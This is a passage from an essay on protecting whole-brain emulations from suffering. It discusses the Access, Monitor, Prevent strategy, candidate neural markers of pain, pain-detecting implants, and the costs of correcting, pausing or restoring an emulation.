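Saad and Bradley's main proposal is a strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent. Engineers would create an advanced digital mind only if a gradual replacement like the one in the thought experiment could turn a normally functioning human brain into it without changing the brain's organisation. Its experiences should then resemble the human's, which gives the engineers access to them. The engineers would then monitor the system for functional markers of suffering (the behaviour and patterns of brain activity that accompany suffering in people) and prevent it from entering states that have them.

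One way to prevent those states is to shield the system from harmful stimuli, as Sandberg's painkiller does. If the inferential view is right, this isn't enough, and the engineers also have to monitor what the brain does when harmful stimuli are absent. Saad and Bradley's strategy allows for that, since its markers include internal activity. It also includes the option of changing how the system processes stimuli.

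The weak point in monitoring an emulation for suffering is the choice of markers. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (Campero, 2024) lists 13 features that researchers have proposed as part of pleasant or unpleasant experience. One is a nociceptive signal that crosses an intensity threshold. Another is a pattern of predictions and errors about signals from inside the body. Both should usually be present in an ordinary injury, but an emulation with no nociceptive input would never show the threshold marker and might still show the predictive one. Engineers would then have to decide which theory of pain to believe, although monitoring was supposed to help them prevent suffering without settling such questions.

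The Neurologic Pain Signature may miss pain that has no stimulus, so recordings of the original person would be a better way to test whether an emulation is in pain. If a patient had regular attacks of pain before the scan, researchers could record her brain activity during the attacks and look for the same pattern in the emulation. The comparison would be coarse, because no method records every neuron in a living human brain, but it would use the kind of pain that the emulation is likely to have.

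New Atlas' *Brain implant instantly detects relieves chronic pain* describes an experimental implant that already combines monitoring and prevention. It detects pain signals in the anterior cingulate cortex and responds by stimulating part of the prefrontal cortex. The anterior cingulate also responds to other unpleasant events, so a similar monitor in an emulation might register fear as pain. This error would be serious in a pain study, but much less so if the aim is to prevent suffering of any kind.

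An operator can watch an emulation without making it less faithful to the original person, since reading a program's state need not change it. Intervening does make it less faithful, because every correction moves the emulation away from what that person would have gone on to feel and do. Pausing the software avoids this, but it stops the emulation's life along with its pain. Restoring an earlier backup would erase the emulation's memory of the pain, but if the backup contains the same expectation and the same sensory signals are still missing, the pain will probably return.
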